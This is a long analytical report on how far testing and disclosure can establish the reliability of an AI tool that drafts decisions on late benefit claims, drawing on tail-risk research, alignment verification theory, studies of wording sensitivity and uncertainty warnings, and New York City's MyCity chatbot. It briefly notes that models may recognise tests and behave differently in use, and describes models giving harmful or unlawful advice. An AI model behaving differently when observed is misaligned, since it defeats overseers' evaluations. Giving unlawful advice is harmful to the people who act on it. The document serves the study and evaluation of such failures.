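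One reply is that testers already know something before a test begins. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its miles without an accident, although its makers took many precautions before it reached the road. Suppose a developer thinks its model's error rate is either 1% or 1 in 10,000. If the developer gave the higher rate a 10% chance before the test, 300 clean files reduce that to about 0.6%. If it gave the two rates equal chances, the higher one is still about 5% likely. Earlier evidence helps, but the conclusion depends heavily on how good that evidence was, as the post concedes. Even then, 300 clean files can hardly distinguish an error rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million, because a model with either rate would almost certainly pass.

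This limit matters less for late claims than for aircraft. If officials disagree with one another on one file in ten, a bound of 1% is tighter than the agency needs for ordinary errors. The limit still matters for rare, severe errors, such as refusing everyone whose file contains a particular form.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a model that answers a request well once may still have a small chance of answering it badly. Recent research tries to estimate how often a model will fail without having to observe the failures first. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took its single most likely reply, but gave at least one harmful answer to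 74.0% of them when they sampled 10,000 replies to each.

These small chances can serve as a warning of larger ones among files not yet tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the chance of a bad answer to each test question and extrapolate from the ten highest. Suppose a model wrongly refuses the worst file in ten in 0.1% of runs, and the worst in a hundred in 1% of runs. Their method assumes that each tenfold increase in files multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor, where $p$ is the chance that the model wrongly refuses the worst file. In this example $-\ln p$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two thirds. Multiplying by two thirds again gives 3.1, then 2.0, which correspond to forecast wrong refusal rates of about 5% for the worst file in a thousand and 13% for the worst in ten thousand.

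Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but an error of that size could mean forecasting 10 wrongly refused claimants when the true number is 100. The method also assumes that the test questions and the later ones come from the same source, so it can't forecast what happens after the agency redesigns its letters.

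Another approach makes the failure more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues adjust a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sample from that, and give each answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the altered model refuses a deserving claimant in 100 of 500 runs, and each of those refusals is 2,000 times less likely from the original. The estimate for the original is

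$$\frac{100}{500} \times \frac{1}{2{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

Angell and colleagues report that this matches brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids using a second model by repeatedly shifting sampling to half-written answers that look likely to end in the failure.

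In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the rates of rare failures without access to the model's internals. They break a rare failure into a series of more common steps. If 10% of prompts produce a somewhat long answer, 10% of those a very long one, and 10% of those an endless one, the rate of endless answers is 1 in 1,000. They estimate such rates with as few as 200 evaluations. But each rate applies to a particular distribution of prompts. They used artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn readers not to treat the results as rates in real use.

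The estimates are also least reliable for the rarest failures, where a developer most needs them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) says that existing methods can be biased for these failures or return an estimate of zero, which a developer could easily mistake for safety.

Failures are also harder to detect for late claims. Williams and colleagues, whose simulations replay past conversations, point out that coverage depends on having enough conversations and a way to notice the failures in them. All these methods need a quick way to recognise a failure, such as counting words or asking an AI judge. But refusing a late claim is wrong only if officials would have excused the claimant, and the developer has to ask them to find out. It can generate 300,000 model verdicts in a few days, but it can't collect that many blind human verdicts.

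### Cases that the rule does not settle

Some future cases would have no right answer to test against, even with unlimited files and officials. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the *open texture* of rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that the people who wrote the rule didn't foresee toy cars and so never decided how much quiet in the park they would give up for children's pleasure, which means someone has to decide when the first toy car arrives.

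The good-cause rules have the same feature. Suppose a claimant applies late because a caller using a cloned voice claimed to be from the agency and told her the deadline had moved. The rules excuse people whom the agency misinformed, but the agency didn't misinform her. Officials may well excuse her after some debate, but a developer that tested its model before anyone had thought of this fraud would have had no human verdict to compare with the model's.

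The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy makes the more radical claim, known as *particularism*, that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from a library. Similarly, having a representative normally weakens a claimant's excuse for filing late, because the representative could have filed for her. But if he told her that he had filed when he hadn't, the same fact is her excuse. A model that responds correctly to a representative in 50 test files may therefore respond wrongly in the next, where that fact should affect the judgement differently. This also limits tests that change one fact at a time, because the effect a change should have depends on the rest of the file.

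Dancy concludes that moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. His critics reply that a principle can include its own exceptions. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, for example, argue that a principle can describe how the significance of a fact changes from case to case. "Return what you borrow to its rightful owner" covers the case of the stolen book. A principle for late claims might be that the agency excuses people who did what it could reasonably expect of them, which would explain why a representative sometimes hurts a claim and sometimes helps it.

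The critics seem right that Dancy's examples don't rule out principles, and people can learn from a limited number of cases. A new official may see a few hundred files in training and then decide thousands of others sensibly. But the principle about reasonable expectations works only for someone who can tell what is reasonable, which is the ability the developer wants to test. A model might have learned that ability, or it might have learned only that the word "representative" usually goes with a refusal. Neither Hart nor Dancy gives any reason to think testing can't help distinguish the two. For cases the rule leaves open, the developer can test whether the model refers them to an official instead of deciding them confidently.

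### What undecidability does and does not rule out

Some people go further and argue from two results in computer science that verification is impossible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice showed in 1953 that the same holds for every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

No checker can read every program and determine whether it will ever wrongly refuse a claimant. For any program P, we could write a new one that first runs P and then, if P stops, refuses a claimant who deserves to be excused. The new program makes a wrong refusal exactly when P stops, so a checker that could detect wrong refusals in every program could also determine whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible.

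The proof rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. For example, a program that excuses claimants based on eight yes-or-no facts has only 256 possible inputs, so a developer can check them all. Engineers also write programs in restricted forms that are easier to verify.

A language model that reads a file of limited length and gives a verdict of limited length is also a finite system, and it always stops. Someone could in principle test every input, but a file of just 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{5000}$ possible versions, which is again too many to test. Undecidability becomes more relevant if the model can write and run its own programs with no limit on time or memory, though a deployer can impose limits. The more serious obstacle to a mathematical proof is that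 nobody can write down exactly what counts as a wrong refusal.

### A short test that can verify alignment

However, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) prove in *Value Alignment Verification* that, under certain assumptions, a very short test can establish how an agent will behave in situations it has never faced. They compare it to a driving test because the same fixed set of questions works for any agent.

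In their setting, a robot moves between *states* and collects a reward in each. A *policy* $\pi'$ is its rule for choosing actions, and the reward function $R$ expresses what the human wants. The value $V_R^{\pi'}(s)$ is the total reward that the policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the most that any policy could expect. The robot is *ε-value aligned* if

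$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi'}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Wherever the robot starts, its choices are at most ε worse for the human than the best possible choices. Alignment is exact when ε is zero.

The short test relies on two assumptions. The robot must be *rational*, meaning that it always picks the action with the highest expected total under some reward function of its own. And the human's and the robot's reward functions must both be weighted sums of the same known features:

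$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s).$$

The two may differ only in the weights $w$.

In one example, a robot crosses an island. The human's weights are 50 points for the green goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue square of water. Two questions are enough to test whether the robot's routes will match the human's. In the first, the robot chooses between going to the goal and visiting more white squares, and in the second between white squares and water. Each correct answer rules out every set of weights that would have led to the opposite answer. Under all the remaining weights, the robot's best routes are also the human's best routes, so nobody has to test the robot on each square.

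The same reasoning would apply to a model that decided late claims by adding fixed points for illness and agency error and subtracting points for each week of delay. The developer could narrow down the point values with a few well-chosen comparisons, then predict the model's verdicts on untested claims.

### Why two environments can be enough

Brown and colleagues also prove that if the tester can build any environment and see everything the robot would do there, two environments are enough to verify ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and human reward function. This theorem still requires the robot to be rational, but it doesn't require linear features.

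The method measures how much the robot values each state by offering it a gamble. Rewards are rescaled so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1. In every other state, the robot can stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to the worst. A rational robot stays if it values its current state at more than $\alpha$ and gambles if it values it at less.

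Suppose the human values a state at 0.60 and the permitted error is 0.05. In the first environment, the tester sets $\alpha$ at 0.55, and the robot should stay. In the second, the tester sets $\alpha$ at 0.65, and the robot should gamble. A robot that does both must value the state at between 0.55 and 0.65. The tester does this for all the states at once, with a different $\alpha$ for each. A robot that passes in both environments has nearly the same reward function as the human, and because it is rational, it will behave nearly optimally by the human's standards in any environment. The permitted error is $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/2$, where $\gamma$ is the factor that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay, so that small errors can't add up to more than $\epsilon$ over time.

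Counting only the two environments understates the testing required, because the robot makes a choice in every state of both. With one state for each of the 531,441 combinations of facts, the tester would have to inspect more than a million choices. The theorem shows that the developer doesn't need a new test for every setting in which the same states occur, but the developer may still need to test most of the states.

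### Why watching actions is not enough

Brown and colleagues prove that if the tester can't assume the policy is rational and knows nothing else about it, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, even in a small problem. This is because the policy may act partly at random. A model that wrongly refuses a certain claimant in one run out of 1,000 isn't exactly aligned, but it has a 74% chance of making no mistakes in 300 runs on her file. More runs lower this probability, but never to zero.

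A developer can sometimes do better by reading the probability of each verdict directly from the model instead of sampling verdicts. Brown and colleagues note that a tester who could do this in every state could verify alignment if the number of states is finite. But the tester would have to check every state, because a policy with no assumed structure may do anything in an unchecked state.

Approximate tests are less strict, but they too were less accurate outside the idealised setting. In a driving simulation with an artificial human whose preferences followed a known formula, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

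### Do language models meet the assumptions?

Language models' choices sometimes depend on what the options are called, though a rational agent's shouldn't. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined an earlier experiment in which models chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the models' preferences, and swapping the labels between the two outcomes also changed the results.

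They also found that some kinds of people appeared more often under one label than the other in the original scenarios, so a model that tended to answer "Case 1" whatever the scenario could appear to favour the elderly, for example. With balanced scenarios, some models showed no significant preference on several dimensions and seemed to choose at random. The models did much better when the scenario wasn't a dilemma, and stayed accurate when the wording changed. This suggests that wording matters most when the considerations on each side are nearly equal, as they often are in contested late claims.

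The way a question is worded can also change a model's judgement. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested were biased towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice changed when the question was reversed. People didn't show this bias. A model with such a bias might answer "no" both to "Should the agency excuse this claimant?" and to "Should the agency refuse this claimant?"

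Rewording still causes problems, though newer models may be steadier than the old ones used in these experiments. Angell and colleagues found in 2026 that ordinary rewrites of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, although their models were small. Libert and colleagues, who included newer models in their experiments, also found large effects from rewording. Even a deployer that fixes the wording of its own question can't control how claimants word their letters.

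A model's verdicts might still be roughly rational when averaged over many wordings. The developer could then predict its average behaviour, but not necessarily its verdict on a single claimant's letter. These predictions also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and there is some reason to doubt this because models may recognise when they are being tested.

The assumption of shared linear features is harder to assess. A weighted sum gives each feature the same effect in every case, and Dancy denies that features work this way. Brown and colleagues answer that features can be as complex as the tester likes. A feature such as "had a representative who falsely said he had filed" would handle the earlier example. Brown and colleagues add that robots can now detect when their features fail to explain what a human wants and ask about the missing ones. They also say that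 an approximate set of features can still produce a useful test.

Richer features require a longer test, however. With twelve facts that each take three values, a model that adds up points has 24 weights to determine, two for each fact. If the effect of each fact can also depend on any one other fact, the 66 pairs of facts add four weights each, for a total of 288, plus one for the starting level. If every combination can matter separately, there are 531,441 numbers to determine. A test of 300 files is more than enough for the first model, barely enough for the second even without noise, and far too small for the third.

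The dispute over how far test results generalise is largely about how simply the model decides. Nobody has shown that a language model decides late claims by adding up points, and the experiments with wording suggest that irrelevant features have weights too. But supposing that the model judges every combination of features independently would be just as extreme. A developer can partly check this by fitting a simple points model to the language model's verdicts on half the files and seeing how well it predicts the verdicts on the other half. If it predicts them well, a short test supports broader conclusions.

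### Choosing better cases

A developer can't test everything, but it can learn more from the same number of test cases by choosing them according to what it wants to know.

*Stratified sampling* takes extra files of a rare kind and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose 5% of late claims involve a lost notice. A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them. The developer instead draws 150 claims with lost notices and 150 others, and finds that the model errs on 30 of the first group (20%) and 3 of the second (2%). The error rate across all claims is then

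$$0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.029,$$

or 2.9%. Simply pooling the 300 files would give 11%. The developer gets a sensible overall figure and a much better estimate for lost notices than 15 files could provide.

For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest sampling more heavily where trouble seems likely. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million, and heavier sampling would improve those odds. But testers need some idea of where to look, and Williams and colleagues warn that this approach won't reveal failures that arise only from new abilities that weren't needed in old conversations.

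Software testers use *combinatorial designs*, which choose cases so that every pair of values appears together at least once. The twelve facts have 594 such pairs. Each file contains 66 of them, and fewer than 20 well-chosen files can include them all. If the model goes wrong whenever a lost notice coincides with a previous late claim, at least one of these files will contain both. The developer would run each file several times and use rewritten letters, in case the wording affects the result. The files can still miss an error that occurs only when three or more facts combine. They also don't give an error rate, since they aren't a random sample of real claims, and some of the combinations may be absurd.

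*Adversarial search* looks for failures directly. A second model could repeatedly rewrite a claimant's letter, without changing the facts, until the first model changes its verdict. Officials then check whether the new verdict is wrong. One confirmed failure disproves a claim that the model never makes that mistake, and the developer can add the letter to later tests. But as Eshra and colleagues point out, such a search shows where a model fails, not how often. A thousand failures, each on a single strange letter, may matter less than one that affects every claimant with an old address. Finding no failures is reassuring only to the extent that the search was good.

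These methods work best together. A developer with 600 files might use 300 random ones to estimate the overall rate, 200 more for rare kinds of excuse, and the remaining 100 for pairs of facts and adversarial letters. The developer should report the results separately, because a figure that combined the adversarial failures with the random ones would not describe any real group of claims.

Giving the model less to decide may be the most effective step. If it handles only claims that depend on just four of the facts, each with three possible values, there are 81 combinations. At ten minutes a file, three officials could each judge a file for every combination in under two days. The model would still have to handle different wordings, and any claim that involves something else would go to an official.

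A person or a program has to recognise those other claims, and missing one would give the model a case that nobody tested. If the agency can identify them from fixed entries on the form, such as whether the claimant has a representative, ordinary software can do this reliably. If identifying them takes a careful reading of the letter, the sorting also depends on context, so the developer has to test it too, including on claims that look routine until the last page.

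## Whether disclosure changes what deployers and users do

A developer that can't test every kind of late claim can still tell agencies which kinds it tested and where the model failed. This helps a claimant whose notice went missing only if the developer publishes the weakness, someone at the agency reads about it and understands it, and the official with her file then decides differently. Suppose 80% of agencies could find the weakness in the developer's documents, half of those read about it, half of the readers understood it, and half of those changed what they did. Disclosure would then affect

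$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.10$$

of agencies, or one in ten. These numbers are invented, but they show how moderate losses at each step can add up to a large one.

### What developers publish

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share AI models, as it stood in October 2022. About 43% of the 74,970 models had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. (A keyword search identified the sections, so the percentages are approximate.)

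The 100 most downloaded models had better cards, with 39% covering limitations and 47% covering evaluation. But 89.2% of the limitations sections in this group contained a disclaimer, such as that the model is not intended for production. Across all the cards, evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set. An agency could not learn how a model handles lost notices from either such a disclaimer or a single score.

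These figures are four years old, and many people who upload models have no customers to answer to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall is hard to interpret because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. Every company submitted its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to search for six companies' disclosures. Some companies did disclose less, though. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

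The individual questions are more useful to a buyer than the average:

| What the company discloses about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use, and which uses it permits and forbids | 13 |
| Results of tests of what the model can do | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
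| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |

The last row matters because a model trained on the test questions may get a high score from memory. An agency can't rule this out for any of the 13 companies.

Companies seem most willing to publish information that protects or promotes them. Wan and colleagues point out that terms of use help a developer defend itself in court and good capability scores help it sell the model, whereas reporting risks could invite lawsuits.

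Pressure from buyers may help, since the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Companies also respond to direct requests. Those taking part in the 2024 index published new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. So thirty agencies that asked for results on lost notices might well get them.

Some AI developers don't publish information even when the law requires it. EU law requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. Four of the five summaries they could find met the legal standard, and some of those came from small teams, so the task can't be very hard.

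### Whether anyone reads it

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether model cards affect how much people use a model. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team then compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with downloads of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

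For 16 of the models, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. For the other 26, which received their cards a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in their comparison group. The researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the group of 26, but the 29% rise could also be partly luck.

Even if downloads really did rise by 29%, that wouldn't show that anyone had read about a model's limits. A long, well-written model card may attract people as a good product description does. A card that warned people away from an unsuitable model should reduce downloads among those people, but the total number of downloads wouldn't show this. This is very weak evidence for an agency to rely on when choosing a benefits tool.

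An agency also has a problem that someone downloading a model alone doesn't, because the person who reads the card may not be the person who needs it. A purchasing team might study the disclosure before buying the tool, and an official who joins the following year might sign refusals without learning that the tool is weak on lost notices. Staff turnover had already left gaps of this kind at the agency that was testing a housing-aid model.

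### What people do when a model sounds unsure

A warning inside the model's answer is harder to miss. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested such warnings on 404 people in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024). Participants could look things up while answering eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. One group had no AI, and the others saw an AI answer to each question, adapted from a Microsoft search assistant's replies in July 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on half of them.

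In one of the groups with AI, the system never expressed uncertainty. In the second, half of its answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in the third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers got the phrase.

| Group | Gave the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong (implied) |
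|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 67% |
| "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 52% |
| "It's not clear" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 60% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 34% |

The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the other two, because the AI was right exactly half the time. If people give the AI's answer on a share $a$ of the questions it gets right and a share $b$ of those it gets wrong, then

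$$\text{agreement} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{a+(1-b)}{2},$$

so $b$ is agreement minus accuracy, plus 0.5. The result is rough, since the published percentages are estimates from a statistical model and not raw counts.

The first-person warnings led people to repeat fewer of the AI's mistakes, but people still repeated about half of them. People who never saw the AI gave the same wrong answers about a third of the time. The impersonal phrases had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant.

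The warnings also only brought people's accuracy back to about the level of those who had no AI, who finished faster than the group with plain answers. So in this experiment the warnings mostly made up for accuracy that people had lost by using the AI. This is partly because the AI was wrong half the time, which is too often for a benefits tool that anyone should buy. With a more accurate tool, warnings would help less, and people would lose more by doubting good advice.

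The participants showed little sign of rejecting good advice. By the same arithmetic, they gave the AI's answer on about 95% of the questions it got right when it answered plainly, and on about 98% when it gave first-person warnings. But they knew little about the questions. An official with ten years' experience of late claims would have her own opinions, and a warning might encourage her to overrule the tool when it is right.

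Surprisingly, the warnings helped even though they carried no information about which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people were about as accurate on answers without a warning (73.6%) as on answers with one (75.7%), so the phrase probably made them more careful in general. Eight questions are too few to show whether this effect lasts, and an official who sees the same phrase on half her drafts every day may soon stop noticing it.

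Developers also have a commercial reason to leave out first-person warnings. People who saw these warnings rated their willingness to use the system at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw plain answers.

The exact wording seems to strongly affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on answers that opened with "I'm completely sure it's" 92% of the time. They also relied on "I'm pretty certain it's" more often than "I'm pretty sure it's" (80% compared with 52%), although the two phrases mean the same thing. Some of that difference could be chance, because all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Still, a developer can't assume that users will understand a phrase as it was meant.

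Numbers express uncertainty more precisely than words, but Kim and colleagues cite research showing that even experts often misread them. They also cite studies that found models' own expressions of doubt to be poorly calibrated. If so, a user who relies on those expressions may doubt correct answers and trust incorrect ones. Microsoft recommends first-person warnings in its design guidance, but notes that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with their users.

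For about 75% of the questions, the group that saw plain answers said they had based their answer partly on reading the sources the AI linked to, but the researchers recorded a click on a link for only about 3%. Estimates of clicking varied between analyses, and some people may have counted reading the AI's summary as reading the source. Even so, an agency shouldn't rely on officials' own reports of how often they check a draft.

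### New York City's chatbot

New York City told users of its MyCity chatbot to do this kind of checking. The city launched the chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's cloud service, in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In late March 2024 the news organisations The Markup and The City reported that it sometimes advised businesses to break the law.

According to Wilkins in *Fight City Hall*, New York City's chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and told shopkeepers they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot*, it also advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers.

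New York City kept its chatbot online after reports that it had told businesses to break the law. Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams admitted its answers were "wrong in some areas". According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), he said the city was working on the problems and that the chatbot needed real-world use to improve. NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* reports that Julia Stoyanovich, a professor there, called the decision "reckless and irresponsible".

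*Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), from the news site The City, contrasts New York City's original press release for its chatbot with the warning on the chatbot's page. The press release promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages. The page later told users to double-check the chatbot's information using the links provided, and not to use its responses "as legal or professional advice".

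A café owner who followed this warning would get almost no use from the chatbot. If she asks whether she may keep some of the tips, she wants to know what the law allows, so an answer she can't treat as legal advice doesn't help her. If she has to read the linked page closely enough to catch a mistake in the answer, she might as well read the page without asking the chatbot.

The chatbot was still running when Adams left office. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, who faced a $12 billion budget gap, announced that he would shut the chatbot down. TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York’s functionally unusable business* reports that he put its cost at about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) found that the city had not yet set a date for taking it down, while VICE describes it as already gone. The announcement came about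 22 months after the first reports. Money and the change of mayor also played a part, so we can't credit the decision to the reports alone.

We can't tell from this case how well the warning worked on business owners, because no similar group used the chatbot without it. The case is better evidence about the city, which deployed the chatbot. By April 2024 the city had read exact examples of unlawful answers, but it kept the chatbot running and told users to be careful. This left users to catch the errors, although they were the people least able to do so.

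### Vague warnings and specific ones

A better warning might have helped the café owner. A warning that appears on every answer doesn't help her identify which answers are more likely to be wrong.

The sample disclosure for late claims shows how much a specific warning could add. The invented tool advised refusing 522 claimants, nine of them wrongly, so a warning on every refusal would mark a risk of error of about 2%. Suppose 20 of the 522 had said their notice was lost, including the five wrongly refused over lost notices. A warning on only those 20 drafts would mark a 25% risk. An official can recheck 20 files properly but will probably skim 522.

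The experiment with medical questions supports this reply only in part. The first-person warnings improved people's answers even though they were as uninformative as they could be. Impersonal phrases expressing the same doubt had less effect. How a warning is phrased, and whether it appears in the answer itself, may matter as much as how specific it is.

The city's information was specific, so vagueness doesn't explain what it did either. The people who would have had to admit a failure and withdraw the chatbot were not the people its mistakes would harm. An agency that has just spent two years buying a benefits tool may react the same way to a detailed disclosure.

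### Limits that don't depend on a reader

Software can prevent some errors even if nobody reads the disclosure. As suggested earlier, the benefits tool could withhold advice on files that mention a lost notice. New York's chatbot could have shown business owners the relevant page without drawing a conclusion from it. By Wilkins's account, that would have prevented the mistake about tips, because the chatbot had relevant information but analysed it wrongly.

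Lawmakers, too, sometimes restrict the use of a system instead of relying on warnings. Mukundan and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act cites scientific weaknesses in systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions. The Act bans the use of such systems to infer emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, rather than leaving employers and schools to read about the weaknesses and decide for themselves.

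Other limits are weaker than they look. All 13 companies in the transparency index publish the uses they forbid, but these bans only work if the company looks for violations and cuts off the customers responsible. Officials may also ignore a staff manual that tells them to read the whole file before they see the draft. The agency could have the software withhold the draft until officials open the postal log, but they could open it without reading it.

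Limits have drawbacks that warnings don't. The invented tool gave the right advice for seven of the 12 claimants whom officials excused because of a lost notice, and blocking advice on such files would lose those correct answers. The tool also has to detect a lost notice before it can withhold advice, and it will miss some. A developer can build limits only for weaknesses it has found, whereas disclosure can also reveal gaps in its testing. If the limits annoy officials enough, some may paste the file into an ordinary chatbot without them.

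When a model has a known weakness that leads to wrongful refusals, a limit in the software seems safer than a written disclosure, because it works even when nobody has time to read. Mukundan and colleagues also favour such limits, but they haven't tested whether the limits lead to better decisions than disclosure alone.

### A trial that would separate the explanations

Most of this evidence could mean either that warnings fail because they are vague or that people follow a draft however specific the warning about it is. An agency could test which is right by having officials decide closed cases again, some with vague warnings and others with specific ones.

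Each official would decide the same 50 files with the tool's drafts. In ten of them, the claimant deserves to be excused because of a lost notice, but the draft advises refusing. The agency would assign officials at random to one of four groups:

| Group | What the officials see |
|---|---|
| General warning | A statement on every draft that the tool can make mistakes |
| Full disclosure | The same statement, plus the developer's complete disclosure before they start |
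| Note on the file | The same statement, plus a note on each lost-notice file that the tool wrongly advised refusing five of 12 such claimants |
| No draft | The same statement, but no draft on lost-notice files |

The main measure is how many of the ten claimants each official wrongly refuses. If the general warning fails because it is vague, officials with a note on the file should do about as well as those who see no draft. If drafts sway officials even when the warning is specific, officials with the note should do about as badly as those with only the general warning. If the note works but the full disclosure doesn't, the developer published useful information, but officials need it on the file.

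The software can record whether officials in the full-disclosure group opened the document, and a short quiz afterwards can test whether they understood it. The agency should also count how often officials overrule good advice on the other 40 files, because a warning that makes them distrust every draft could do more harm than good.

Suppose officials with the general warning wrongly refuse 60% of the ten claimants, and the note reduces this to 40%. If all the decisions were independent, about 97 per group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But ten decisions by one official are not independent, because a strict official tends to be strict throughout. With a correlation of 0.1 between her decisions, the number needed rises by a factor of

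$$1 + (10-1) \times 0.1 = 1.9,$$

to about 184 decisions, or 19 officials per group and 76 in all. One small agency can't spare that many, but several customers of the same developer could run the trial together. They should spread it over several weeks in case officials stop noticing the notes. Ten bad drafts in 50 is also more than a decent tool would produce, and may make officials suspicious, so a version with fewer would be more realistic but would need more officials.

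This trial covers only the officials. Testing whether disclosure changes what agencies buy would require a separate trial, in which purchasing staff choose between two tools for the agency with the seasonal farm workers. One tool has the higher overall score but does badly on excuses about lost notices. Half of the staff, chosen at random, would see results for each kind of excuse, and the other half would see only the overall scores. If most staff in both halves choose the higher-scoring tool, more detailed model cards are unlikely to help the farm workers.
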